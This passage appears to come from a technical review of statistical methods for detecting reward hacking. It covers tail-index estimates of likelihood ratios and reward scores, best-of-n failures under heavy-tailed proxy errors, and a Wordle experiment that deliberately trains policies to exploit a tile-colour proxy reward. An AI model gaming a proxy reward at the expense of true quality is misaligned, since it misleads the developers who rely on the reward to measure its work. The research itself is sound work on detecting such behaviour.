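Zhou based the final verdict on the top 1% of scores, the only threshold where all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test. Only Qwen and the larger Llama model matched in both mean and tail average. Their tail-index estimates differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals, so no pair passed. But the top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300 values, below Zhou's own minimum of 500. The stability gate also can't be applied in full, because there is no threshold two percentage points higher. The standard error of the difference is about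 0.08, so the data are compatible with a true difference from slightly below zero to about 0.25. Zhou cautiously interprets the result as a failure to detect a difference of at least 0.10 in the one suitable pair.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, reports many differences in a similar setting. Wang scored the factual errors of 21 models for severity, from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and measured how steeply their frequency falls as severity rises. When language models judged severity, 31 of the 210 model pairs had similar error rates but non-overlapping intervals for this slope. With human scoring the count rose to 85, which is hard to interpret because people scored only 519 responses from 15 models, enough for only 105 pairs.

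The choice of threshold can also reverse a comparison between models. When Wang chose the threshold separately for each model, larger models had heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. With one fixed threshold for all models, the correlation was about +0.8, so larger models had lighter tails. Wang argues that both results are real and describe different parts of the distribution. Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no "correct threshold", because the body of a distribution changes gradually into its tail.

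### How many responses a comparison needs

An estimate of k from M exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + k)/√M. As Belzile and Davison note, this holds whether the analyst fixes the threshold or the number of top values, so it applies to the 3√S rule for k-hat. If two models have similar k and their samples are independent, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of

(1 + k) × √(2/M).

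A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of samples, the true difference d must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. It must therefore be at least 2.80 standard errors, which gives Zhou's bound:

M ≥ 15.7 × (1 + k)² / d².

Near k = 0, detecting a difference of 0.1 in k takes about 1,570 exceedances per model. Zhou used the top 5% of scores, so the study would have needed about 31,400 prompts, slightly more than it had. Under the 3√S rule, M exceedances require (M/3)² responses, so 1,570 exceedances require about 274,000 responses per model.

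| k | Difference to detect | Exceedances per model | Responses per model under 3√S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1,570 | 274,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3,530 | 1.39 million |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 4,540 | 2.29 million |
| 0 | 0.2 | 392 | 17,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 883 | 86,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many exceedances and 16 times as many responses. At 2,000 tokens per response, two samples of 274,000 responses contain about 1.1 billion tokens. Even the 217,454 responses that Mao and colleagues analyzed would yield only about 1,400 exceedances. With 4,000 responses per model, the test would reliably detect only differences of at least 0.29 near k = 0 and 0.43 near k = 0.5.

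Using the top 5% instead would keep about 71,000 of the 1.39 million responses. But a fixed share violates the condition that M/S shrink to zero, and Belzile and Davison advise against it.

The bound is a minimum because Zhou's criteria are stricter than the test used to derive it. In simulations with exact generalized Pareto data and 1,500 exceedances, a true difference of 0.15 met the criteria in 90% of trials. A true difference of 0.10 met them in only about 46%, because about half of the estimated differences fell below the required 0.10. When there was no true difference, at most 4% of trials passed. These simulations are the only evidence that the criteria can detect a real difference, because no pair of language models has passed the full protocol.

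### Applying the gates to likelihood ratios

The check for equal means is unnecessary for W because W averages 1 over base responses for every fine-tuned model. The check's bootstrap interval also becomes unreliable when k is 1/2 or more. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) cites a proof by Athreya that the ordinary bootstrap does not converge to the right distribution for a mean when the variance is infinite.

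Requiring equal tail averages could exclude pairs of models whose tail indices differ. If W follows a Pareto distribution with mean 1 and tail index k, its top tenth averages 10^k, which is 3.2 for k = 0.5 and 4.0 for k = 0.6, so two such models with equal tail averages must have the same k.

It would be better to replace both gates by matching models on response length, KL divergence and the spread of the middle of the log ratio. Bootstrap intervals are much safer for these quantities because estimating them does not require averaging W. For exact Pareto ratios, the KL divergence also determines k, so matched models can differ in k only if at least one ratio has a more complicated distribution, such as a lognormal body with a rare exploit in the tail. A difference of this kind would support the hypothesis about reward hacking.

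The sample-size gate still applies with the bound above, provided that the responses are independent. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole prompts. If two fine-tuned models share a base, the likelihood ratios for both can be computed on the same base responses. The two tail-index estimates may then be correlated, and keeping each response's two ratios together when resampling accounts for this.

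The goodness-of-fit check also applies to likelihood ratios, but they may often fail it. Zhou's second score, the average negative log probability per token under a single Qwen model, is closer to W than toxicity is. With this score, the test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for all four models at every threshold tried. High-scoring examples included code, boilerplate and stray end markers, so the tail mixed very different kinds of text. Pooled likelihood ratios could have the same problem. Repeated short answers and low-precision storage are another problem, since Belzile and Davison note that the test's usual reference values assume unrounded data.

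Any software cap on W, such as verl's, must be removed before the fit, because ratios could otherwise pile up at the cap, as the toxicity scores did near 1. The logit transform does not work here because it is undefined for ratios above 1, and taking logarithms instead would remove the tail.

The stability gate is useful for ratios because a lognormal W gives lower estimates at higher thresholds. If log W has a standard deviation of 2, the local shape is 0.77 at the top 5%, 0.71 at the top 3% and 0.62 at the top 1%. However, the gate's tolerance should depend on the sample size, because halving M typically changes the estimate by about (1 + k)/√M through sampling error alone. With 4,000 responses, halving M from 190 to 95 would lower this lognormal's local shape from 0.76 to 0.69, while sampling error would typically move the estimate by about 0.12. A sample of that size can therefore pass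 the gate at a reasonable tolerance even when W has no power-law tail, so the comparison with simulated lognormal samples is still necessary.

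## Tail measurements on reward scores

Most published tail measurements describe the scores of reward models, not likelihood ratios. A reward's tail affects W differently depending on how the developer uses the reward. For a response that outscores all but one in 10,000 of the base model's responses, best-of-n with n = 1,000 gives a ratio of 905 whatever the response's score, because it uses only the order of the scores. Full training under a KL penalty with β = 1.5 gives the same response a ratio of 155 if the rewards are exponential with mean 1, but only 9.6 if they are normal with standard deviation 1.

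The reward's tail therefore helps predict W under a KL penalty but has no effect on W under best-of-n. Even with a KL penalty, a light-tailed reward can produce ratios that look heavy-tailed if β is small compared with the spread of the scores.

### Two reward models with mostly light tails

Kwa and colleagues wanted to know whether the heavy-tailed errors behind catastrophic Goodhart occur in real reward models. They couldn't observe the errors without the true reward, so they measured the tails of the models' scores. They argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, although heavy tails in the error and the true reward could in principle cancel.

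The researchers tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 2 7B-chat generated by continuing from five random tokens. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and, for Starling, plotted the Hill estimate against the threshold.

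The smaller model's scores on random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores on Llama's text were also roughly normal, and the Hill estimate never stabilized, whereas it would for a power law. Starling's result on random tokens was ambiguous. The tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, with one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high thresholds. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's text because Llama is a more realistic base model than a random token generator.

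A Hill estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence for or against a heavy tail. The top 5% of a standard normal distribution gives about 0.21, although its true index is 0. Adding 5 to every score lowers the estimate to about 0.06 without changing which response scores highest. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, because the training determines only the differences between scores.

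Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring text. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which comes from jailbreak research and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score. After 1,000 iterations on 133-token sequences, the best result had a reward of 2.2377 and a log probability of −1,339.70 under Llama.

Suppose a model writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama. The KL divergence is then

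0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats,

and the average reward rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257.

The second formula in the printed calculation has a minus sign, but only a base reward of −0.3329 gives the stated total. The sequence's likelihood ratio would be about 10^580, yet the reward would barely increase. This change would improve a KL-penalized objective only if β were below about 0.002. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a developer could instead restrict Llama to the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of its own responses.

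The search looked only for high reward, not for fluent text that is merely rare, so it found gibberish. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find a heavier tail. Zhou summarizes them as concluding that current reward models are light-tailed in practice, which is a broad claim to base on two models released by 2023.

Kwa and colleagues ran two further experiments with errors they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. In the first, they added independent random errors to a random true reward and applied best-of-n with n up to 65,536. The true reward kept rising with normal errors. With lognormal or Student t errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations, usually starting to fall at an n between 100 and 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has no finite mean, the true reward never clearly improved.

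In the second experiment, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model with PPO. A reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty to target a fixed divergence. Midway through the run, the model used "the" more than usual but still wrote reasonable text. By the end, the word filled its responses and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. The run shows that training can find such an exploit when the reward has one, but the researchers did not report the likelihood ratios.

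Light tails do not rule out reward hacking either. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimizing against small reward models lowered the true reward. If those models also had light-tailed errors, as the open ones appear to, errors independent of the true reward could not explain the decline. They suggest that the errors depend on the true reward, so that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They also mention that the earlier reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

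### A tail index for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues use a tail estimate to decide how strongly to favor high scores. Their method, Best-of-Tails, draws N responses to a prompt, scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and estimates an index κ from the top √N of them. It assumes that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is

u^(1/κ).

Best-of-Tails applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), which is very large when a reward score r is close to 1. A large estimate κ therefore means that many responses score near the maximum. The reward itself has a generalized Pareto shape of −κ, so a "heavy" tail in Best-of-Tails is bounded, with most of its probability near the maximum.

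The next step converts κ into a number α between 1 and 2:

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ0),

where κ0 is the median κ across prompts. The method then picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this weight becomes exp(r/λ), the exponential rule. At α = 2, it is 1 + r/λ, the linear rule. Under both rules, a smaller λ gives high scores more relative weight.

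The table shows the largest W that each rule would produce with λ = 0.1 and unlimited samples. With N samples, W also cannot exceed N, for the same reason as in best-of-n.

| κ | Share of scores above 0.9 | Largest W, exponential rule | Largest W, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 421 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 56% | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A larger κ goes with smaller ratios, so κ and the tail index k of the ratio cannot stand in for each other.

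To justify the conversion, Hsu and colleagues compare upper bounds on the loss of true reward under the two rules. Each bound subtracts the gain in proxy reward from a penalty that grows with the proxy's error and the unevenness of the weights. When κ is large, the exponential rule's penalty grows without limit as λ shrinks, while the linear rule's stays bounded. When κ is small, the two penalties are nearly equal and the exponential rule gains more. The small-κ comparison assumes that κ is much smaller than λ. This can fail in practice, since they used a λ of 0.01 in one set of tests and a κ0 of 0.1 in another.

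The tests of the method used two sets of math problems, a set of multiple-choice questions in college mathematics and chemistry, and AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended requests. The math and multiple-choice questions had checkable answers, and a separate reward model graded the responses to AlpacaFarm. Three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters answered the checkable questions, a smaller one answered the AlpacaFarm requests, and four reward models supplied the proxy scores. N ranged from 1 to 1,024.

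Best-of-n and the exponential rule typically raised the true reward at first and lowered it at large N. The linear rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails outperformed all the fixed rules in some settings, such as Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the harder math problems. In others it only matched best-of-n or the linear rule. Hsu and colleagues present these comparisons as curves, without a table of average gains, so it is hard to judge how large the advantage typically is.

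The estimates of κ are also noisy. With N = 1,024, the method uses 32 scores, which gives a standard error of about 18% of κ. With N = 50, it uses seven, and the standard error is about 38%. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples smaller than 50 and about scores that form several clusters. They describe the formula for α as a heuristic.

Setting κ0 to the median also limits the method, because half of the prompts then receive an α above 1.5 however good or bad the reward model is. The method can rank prompts by how crowded their top scores are, but it cannot be used to determine whether a reward model is safe overall.

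### True quality at the top ranks

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the true reward instead. Rank the base model's responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Q(u) be the average true reward at position u. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

V(n) = the integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × n × u^(n−1).

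The factor n × u^(n−1) is the likelihood ratio W for best-of-n. The formula therefore averages the true reward of base responses weighted by W, and the same weighting gives the average true reward of any fine-tuned model. Under best-of-n, the weights are known in advance, and only Q depends on the reward model. With n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of base responses by reward score, so reward model errors in that 1% can greatly change the average true reward of the selected responses while barely affecting an average over all base responses.

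Drawing one more response changes the result only if the new response beats the best so far. The value of another draw therefore depends mainly on how Q changes near position n/(n + 1), which is the 80th percentile for n = 4 and the 99th for n = 99. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that V never has more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first n where another response doesn't improve V.

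They next work out what happens to Q at the very top when the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error. The true reward is bounded. The outcome depends on the type of error:

- With normal errors, Q approaches the highest possible true reward, and best-of-n keeps improving.
- With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, Q levels off above the base model's average.
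- With heavy-tailed errors, Q returns to the base model's average, so V eventually falls if best-of-n has helped at all.

To see why, suppose half of the responses are correct, with a true reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. An incorrect response needs an error of 5 to reach a score of 5, while a correct one needs an error of only 4. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is correct when errors have a scale of 1.

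| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 73% | 55% |

With normal errors, the larger error becomes less and less likely relative to the smaller one as the score increases. With Laplace errors, their relative probability stays constant. With Student t errors, the two become almost equally likely, so a very high score provides almost no information about correctness.

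In this pass-or-fail setting, best-of-n starts to get worse at a smaller n when the errors have a heavier tail. The best n is 5 when the errors follow a t distribution with one degree of freedom (k = 1), 11 with three (k = 1/3), and between 22 and 24 with five (k = 1/5).

The weak assumption is again that the error is independent of the true reward. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the true reward, best-of-n converges to the true reward level where the spread is widest. If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-n ends up worse than random selection, even though the errors have no heavy tail.

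Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same conclusion for correct and incorrect answers with normally distributed scores. Best-of-n first helps and then harms when correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

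n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct scores and 1.5 for incorrect scores, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for incorrect scores is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. A modest change in the spread of incorrect scores can thus determine whether a developer ever sees the decline.

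### Failures in synthetic and real data

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 synthetic settings, which combined three distributions of true reward, six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward, and nine types of error. Each setting had 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. In 54 of the settings, the true reward was uniform, which fits the theory's assumption of a bounded reward. V turned downward in 24 of these, kept rising in 20, and leveled off or gave no clear result in 10.

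All 24 downturns came from t-distributed errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom still have a power-law tail, but V kept rising up to n = 512, the largest n tested, because the return to the base average is so slow that the turning point lies at a larger n. Knowing only that an error is heavy-tailed is therefore not enough to predict whether best-of-n will fail at a practical n.

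A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and shrank the drop after it from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true reward.

Another 12 settings used normally distributed errors whose spread differed between responses. In the six settings where the best responses had the noisiest scores, V was still rising at n = 512. V fell in four of the six settings where the worst responses had the noisiest scores, and in one of those four it dropped below the level of random selection. In another of the four, the proxy still ranked pairs of responses correctly 83% of the time.

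Real reward models failed much less often. In a controlled study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without it. Of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and scoring condition, only one showed a statistically clear drop in accuracy as n grew. When Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). When it scored them with the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 64, and the later drop was within sampling error.

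Two controls count against the missing question as the explanation for the drop. When the researchers replaced each question with "[Question omitted]" but kept the usual layout of a user's question followed by an answer, the drop shrank to 0.8 points. Pairing answers with the wrong questions gave a drop of 1.0 points. Neither drop was significant. In the failing condition, the answer had occupied the user's turn, a format that the reward model may have handled badly. That condition also removed the question, so the study does not show that the format alone caused the failure.

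Gui and colleagues then analyzed PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks. They tested thirteen reward models, which gave 65 pairs of reward model and task. In six pairs, the top-scoring eighth of responses had a smaller share of correct answers than the full set. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Correct ranking of pairs | Best n | Loss of accuracy from best n to n = 32 |
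|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus met the researchers' strict test for a rise followed by a fall. Four of the six models ranked pairs worse than chance, so their errors extended beyond the tail. Any selection by their scores did harm. Optimizing a proxy that starts out worse than chance would probably not count as hacking under the stricter definition from Laidlaw and colleagues.

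Starling is the same reward model that Kwa and colleagues found to be mostly light-tailed. Its scores on Llama's chat text looked normally distributed, yet choosing the best of 32 programs by its scores lowered accuracy by 16.5 points. A light tail on chat text therefore did not guarantee good selection on code, where the scores may have a different tail.

The incorrect programs with top scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse without errors and to include documentation and explanation around the code, but less likely to include examples or tests. The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus, the top-scoring eighth was 13.0 points more accurate than average among programs by Llama 3 8B and 12.7 points less accurate than average among those by Claude 3 Haiku.

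### Tails too rare for the pool

A clean result from 32 or 256 responses does not extend to larger n. Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of ranks. Gui and colleagues prove that their V(n) can differ by at most the range of the true reward times

1 − (1 − δ)^n.

If all the bad responses lie in the top one in 10,000, they can lower accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points at n = 32, 9.5 points at n = 1,000 and 63 points at n = 10,000. No finite pool can therefore show that V will keep rising once n exceeds the pool's size. Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into normal ones eventually returns V to the base average, though the decline comes later when the share is smaller.

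This limit matters little for a developer who uses best-of-n with an n no larger than the pool, because responses too rare to appear in the pool are also too rare to be selected often. But reinforcement learning can make a response with a base probability of 10^(−8) common, and such a response would probably not appear in either the 16,000 texts in the study by Kwa and colleagues or the PPE responses.

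### Scores alone or scores with labels

Best-of-Tails needs only the scores, while the audit by Gui and colleagues requires correctness labels for the responses. Gui and colleagues argue that the labels are essential because the distribution of scores does not determine Q. Two reward models can produce identical score distributions even if the top 1% of responses are all correct under one and all wrong under the other, and a method that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the two.

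A score-only index can also change when nothing relevant has changed. If κ is 1, replacing each score r with 1 − (1 − r)^4 raises κ to 4 but keeps every response in the same order. Best-of-n therefore selects the same responses, but Best-of-Tails becomes more cautious if κ0 stays the same.

The PPE data allow a partial test. Gui and colleagues split each of the 65 combinations into two halves, used one half to choose a limit on n, and checked whether the limit helped on the other. The limit clearly helped in nine of 130 cases. They then measured how well three signals identified those nine cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

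| Signal | Needs labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top eighth minus overall accuracy | Yes | 0.983 |
| Correct ranking of pairs | Yes | 0.972 |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 0.355 |

The spread of the scores did worse than chance, which counts against one simple score-only signal but not against Best-of-Tails. Gui and colleagues could not test Best-of-Tails because the PPE scores have no common maximum. The first two signals were statistically indistinguishable, so the data support the need for labels much more strongly than the need to focus on the tail. The failing reward models were poor throughout the ranking, and an ordinary accuracy test would have identified them.

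Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the unlabeled scores, assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and use n* to decide when to stop sampling. That assumption would probably have been backward for Starling on MBPP+, where incorrect programs usually outscored correct ones.

Score-only methods remain useful where nobody can check the answers, as with many open-ended requests. Best-of-Tails only adjusts how far to trust high scores, which is a more modest aim than detecting hacking. Its gains over fixed rules suggest that the shape of the scores carries some information in the settings Hsu and colleagues tried, even if it cannot do so in general.

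The argument about labels also applies to W, which a researcher computes without knowing whether any response is good. At the exact optimum under a KL penalty, W and proxy reward rank the responses to a prompt in the same order, so Q also describes true quality at each rank of W. A researcher could grade the 300 responses with the largest ratios and 300 random ones from the same prompts. If about half of the responses are correct, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, small enough to detect a failure as large as Starling's on code.

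## Ratio measurements on hacked and benign policies

No published study appears to have fitted Pareto k-hat or the Hill estimator to whole-response ratios between a fine-tuned language model and its base, then compared the results with measured reward hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on a Wordle-playing model, provides the closest evidence. It reports exact ratios for policies already known to be hacked, harmless or simply bad. But it summarizes them with effective sample sizes (ESS) and largest ratios instead of tail indices, and it compares each policy with another trained policy rather than the base model.

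### The Wordle experiment

In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right position, a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and a grey tile marks a letter that isn't in the word. The experiment used a version restricted to 156 words, so a program could calculate the model's probability for every possible guess. The ratio for a game is the product of the ratios for its guesses, so it has at most six factors, compared with hundreds or thousands for a typical language model response.

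Every policy started from the same model, a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct that the author had trained to imitate a scripted player. Reinforcement learning with a reward for solving games then produced a well-behaved policy, A. Policy A played 2,000 games, with a 15% chance on each turn that a random word replaced its choice. The ratio for each game is the game's probability under the policy being tested divided by its probability under A with the random replacements.

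The random guesses give every word a probability of at least 0.15/156, or about 0.001, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1,040 for one guess or about 10^18 for six. They also lower the ESS on their own. Even policy A without its random guesses could have an ESS as low as 38% of the sample if every game lasted six turns.

### Certifying the hackers

The author identified hackers from their play, without using the ratios. The true reward was a graded score, higher for games solved in fewer turns. The proxy reward gave points for colored tiles.

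The first check, Gate 1, tested whether a proxy was reasonable before any training on it. Policy A had to earn at least 1.5 times as much proxy reward as a random player, and the proxy had to have a correlation of at least 0.30 with the true reward. The second condition resembles the correlation requirement in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking.

| Proxy | A's score divided by random play's | Correlation with true reward | Gate 1 |
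|---|---|---|---|
| Green tiles worth twice as much as yellow | 2.41 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Green and yellow worth the same | 1.91 | 0.72 | Pass |
| Yellow worth more than green | 1.72 | 0.67 | Pass |
| Only yellow counts | 0.79 | −0.16 | Fail |

Gate 2 compared a trained policy with the ancestor on the same 200 secret words. A policy counted as hacked if its proxy reward was higher than the ancestor's and its true reward was lower. A policy could solve more games than the ancestor and still count as hacked if it took long enough to solve them.

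Seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning failed, though some produced better players. Training on the proxy that favored yellow tiles, for example, raised the share of games solved from 0.575 to 0.680. The calculated advantage of exploiting this proxy over ordinary good play was only about 0.04 points. Summing the proxy over turns instead of averaging it raised the advantage to about 1.2 points, because longer games then earned more.

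Hacking appeared briefly in the sixth run, which used the summed proxy. Games lengthened to the full six turns and the training score rose, but by the end of the run the average game lasted 3.75 turns. The seventh run removed the KL penalty and still did not produce a hacking policy. The ancestor's longer games already scored higher on the summed proxy (correlation 0.47), so the exploit was not too rare to find.

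Rarity can also prevent hacking. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) trained its policies on the verdicts of a language-model judge. One policy that started without seeded exploits produced only five responses of the exploit types under study in 76,800 samples. Its exploitation rate never met the study's threshold, a rise of five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

In the Wordle experiment, imitation finally produced hacked policies. A scripted teacher chose the guesses with the highest expected proxy reward, using only the feedback visible to a normal player, and the ancestor was trained to copy it. Training on fewer examples produced a milder hacked policy. For a third version, the teacher pursued colored tiles for about the first four and a half turns and then tried to solve the game.

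| Policy | How the author made it | Games solved | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | Imitation of a scripted solver | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.390 |
| Policy A | Reinforcement learning on solving | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.396 |
| Benign drift | As A, with other settings | 0.550 | 0.255 | 0.396 |
| Benign improver | More imitation of the solver | Not given | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Degraded | Imitation of the ancestor's highest-proxy games | Not given | 0.172 | 0.365 |
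| Strong hacker | Imitation of the proxy-seeking teacher | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.521 |
| Mild hacker | The same, with fewer examples | 0.240 | 0.101 | 0.442 |
| Late-solving hacker | Imitation of the teacher that switches to solving | 0.645 | 0.207 | 0.527 |

The rows come from several rounds of evaluation, and the ancestor's true reward varied between 0.245 and 0.297 from round to round, so small differences mean little. For example, the true reward of an earlier policy, whose teacher switched to solving after four turns, at first seemed to have fallen by 0.051, enough to pass Gate 2. When the author retrained it and compared policies on identical secret words, the changes were −0.002 and +0.002, so the author withdrew the certification.

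The late-solving hacker is also a doubtful case. Its true reward fell by 0.038, less than the drop that failed to replicate. It did worse than the ancestor on 35% of the secret words and better on about 36%. Judging by the solve rates and average scores, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02 or more, unless testing both policies on the same words reduced it considerably. An identical rerun gave the same results, which shows only that the program is deterministic. The strong and mild hackers lost far more true reward, so their classification as hackers is much more secure.

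### ESS and the largest ratios

The author wanted to know whether policy A's games could be used to estimate another policy's proxy reward. Before seeing the results, the author set a minimum ESS of 0.05, as a fraction of the 2,000 games. The floor share in the last column is the fraction of a policy's guesses to which A gives its minimum probability, about 0.001.

| Policy | ESS | Largest ratio | Estimated proxy | Measured proxy | Floor share |
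|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 0.64 | 7.33 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 0.05 |
| Sixth reinforcement-learning run, not hacked | 0.48 | 28.85 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.02 |
| Degraded | 0.12 | 41.94 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.12 |
| Benign improver | 0.03 | 168.68 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.01 |
| Withdrawn, not hacked | 0.00 | 15.30 | 0.504 | 0.563 | 0.12 |
| Late-solving hacker | 0.00 | 63.93 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0.15 |
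| Strong hacker | 0.00 | 223.07 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.15 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 2,041.12 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 0.16 |

In the first tests, on the benign drift policy, the sixth run and the hackers, a low ESS seemed to identify hacking. The next two policies contradicted this. The benign improver's ESS fell below the minimum, although its true reward was about double the ancestor's, and the degraded policy's ESS stayed above the minimum. The withdrawn policy is further evidence against using a low ESS to identify hacking, since its ESS was also 0.00 but its true reward had not changed.

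The largest ratio is an even poorer guide. It was 168.68 for the benign improver and 63.93 for the late-solving hacker. The hacker's value was low because the sample contained too few of the games that this policy tends to play. ESS as a fraction is at least the average ratio divided by the largest one. An ESS that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, so the hacker's ratios averaged less than 0.005 × 63.93, or 0.32, when they should average 1. For the withdrawn policy, the average was below 0.08. Both policies therefore had most of their probability on games missing from the sample, where the ratios could have been far larger.

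A single game can also change the ESS noticeably. If the benign improver's ratios averaged 1, the game with the ratio of 168.68 contributed about 43% of the sum of squared ratios. Without that game, the ESS would have been about 0.04 instead of 0.03, close to the author's minimum.

Distance between two policies is enough to collapse the ESS, and such collapses occur even where nobody suspects hacking. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used the records of 500 hospital patients to evaluate treatment policies. The ESS was one patient both for a policy that chose treatments at random and for a policy learned from data.

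The Wordle data would allow a direct test of the tail. With 2,000 games, the usual rule is to fit k-hat to the 134 largest ratios for each policy. For the late-solving hacker, though, the fit would describe only the games that A played, and an average ratio below 0.32 already suggests that these are the wrong games for measuring the tail.

### A comparison at similar distance

To control for distance from A, the author varied the benign drift policy's sampling temperature, looking for a setting where its ratios had about the same variance as a hacker's. No temperature gave a suitable match for the strong or mild hacker. At the temperatures that matched the strong hacker's variance, the drift policy solved only 24% to 28% of games, so it was no longer a competent player.

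The late-solving hacker had a match at a temperature of 0.80, where the ratio of the two variances was 0.84. The matched policy clearly improved on A, with a true reward of 0.347 compared with 0.256. The author divided the 2,000 games into 20 subsets and calculated six diagnostics on each. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic had to distinguish the two policies and follow the estimated gap between proxy and true reward. Its correlation with that gap had to exceed its correlation with the variance of the ratios by at least 0.15, with both correlations taken in absolute value. The author fixed this rule in advance.

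| Diagnostic | Policy that looked worse | Correlation with the gap | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | Hacker, perfect separation | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the weights | Hacker, perfect separation | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Share of weight in the top 1% of games | Hacker, perfect separation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Estimated proxy reward | Higher for the hacker in most comparisons | 0.04 | 0.32 |
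| Largest ratio | Benign policy in most comparisons | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Variance of the ratios | Benign policy in most comparisons | 0.10 | 1.15 |

None of the six passed. The last two could not have passed, because no correlation exceeds 1. The first three came close, but with only 20 subsets a correlation has a sampling error of about 0.2, so a near miss is not informative. The author also notes that the hacker's reward gap was estimated from the same collapsed weights, so even a pass might have shown only that ESS and the estimated gap were both unstable.

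The perfect separation in the first row may be due to the hacker's distance from the base model, even though the two policies were matched on measured variance. As a fraction of the sample size, ESS equals m²/(m² + v), where m is the average ratio in the sample and v is the variance. Since v was nearly the same for both policies, most of the difference in ESS must come from m, which should be 1 for both but was below 0.32 for the hacker. The sample covered the hacker's games poorly, so the hacker's v was probably far below the true variance and understated how far the hacker had moved.

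### Guesses at the probability floor

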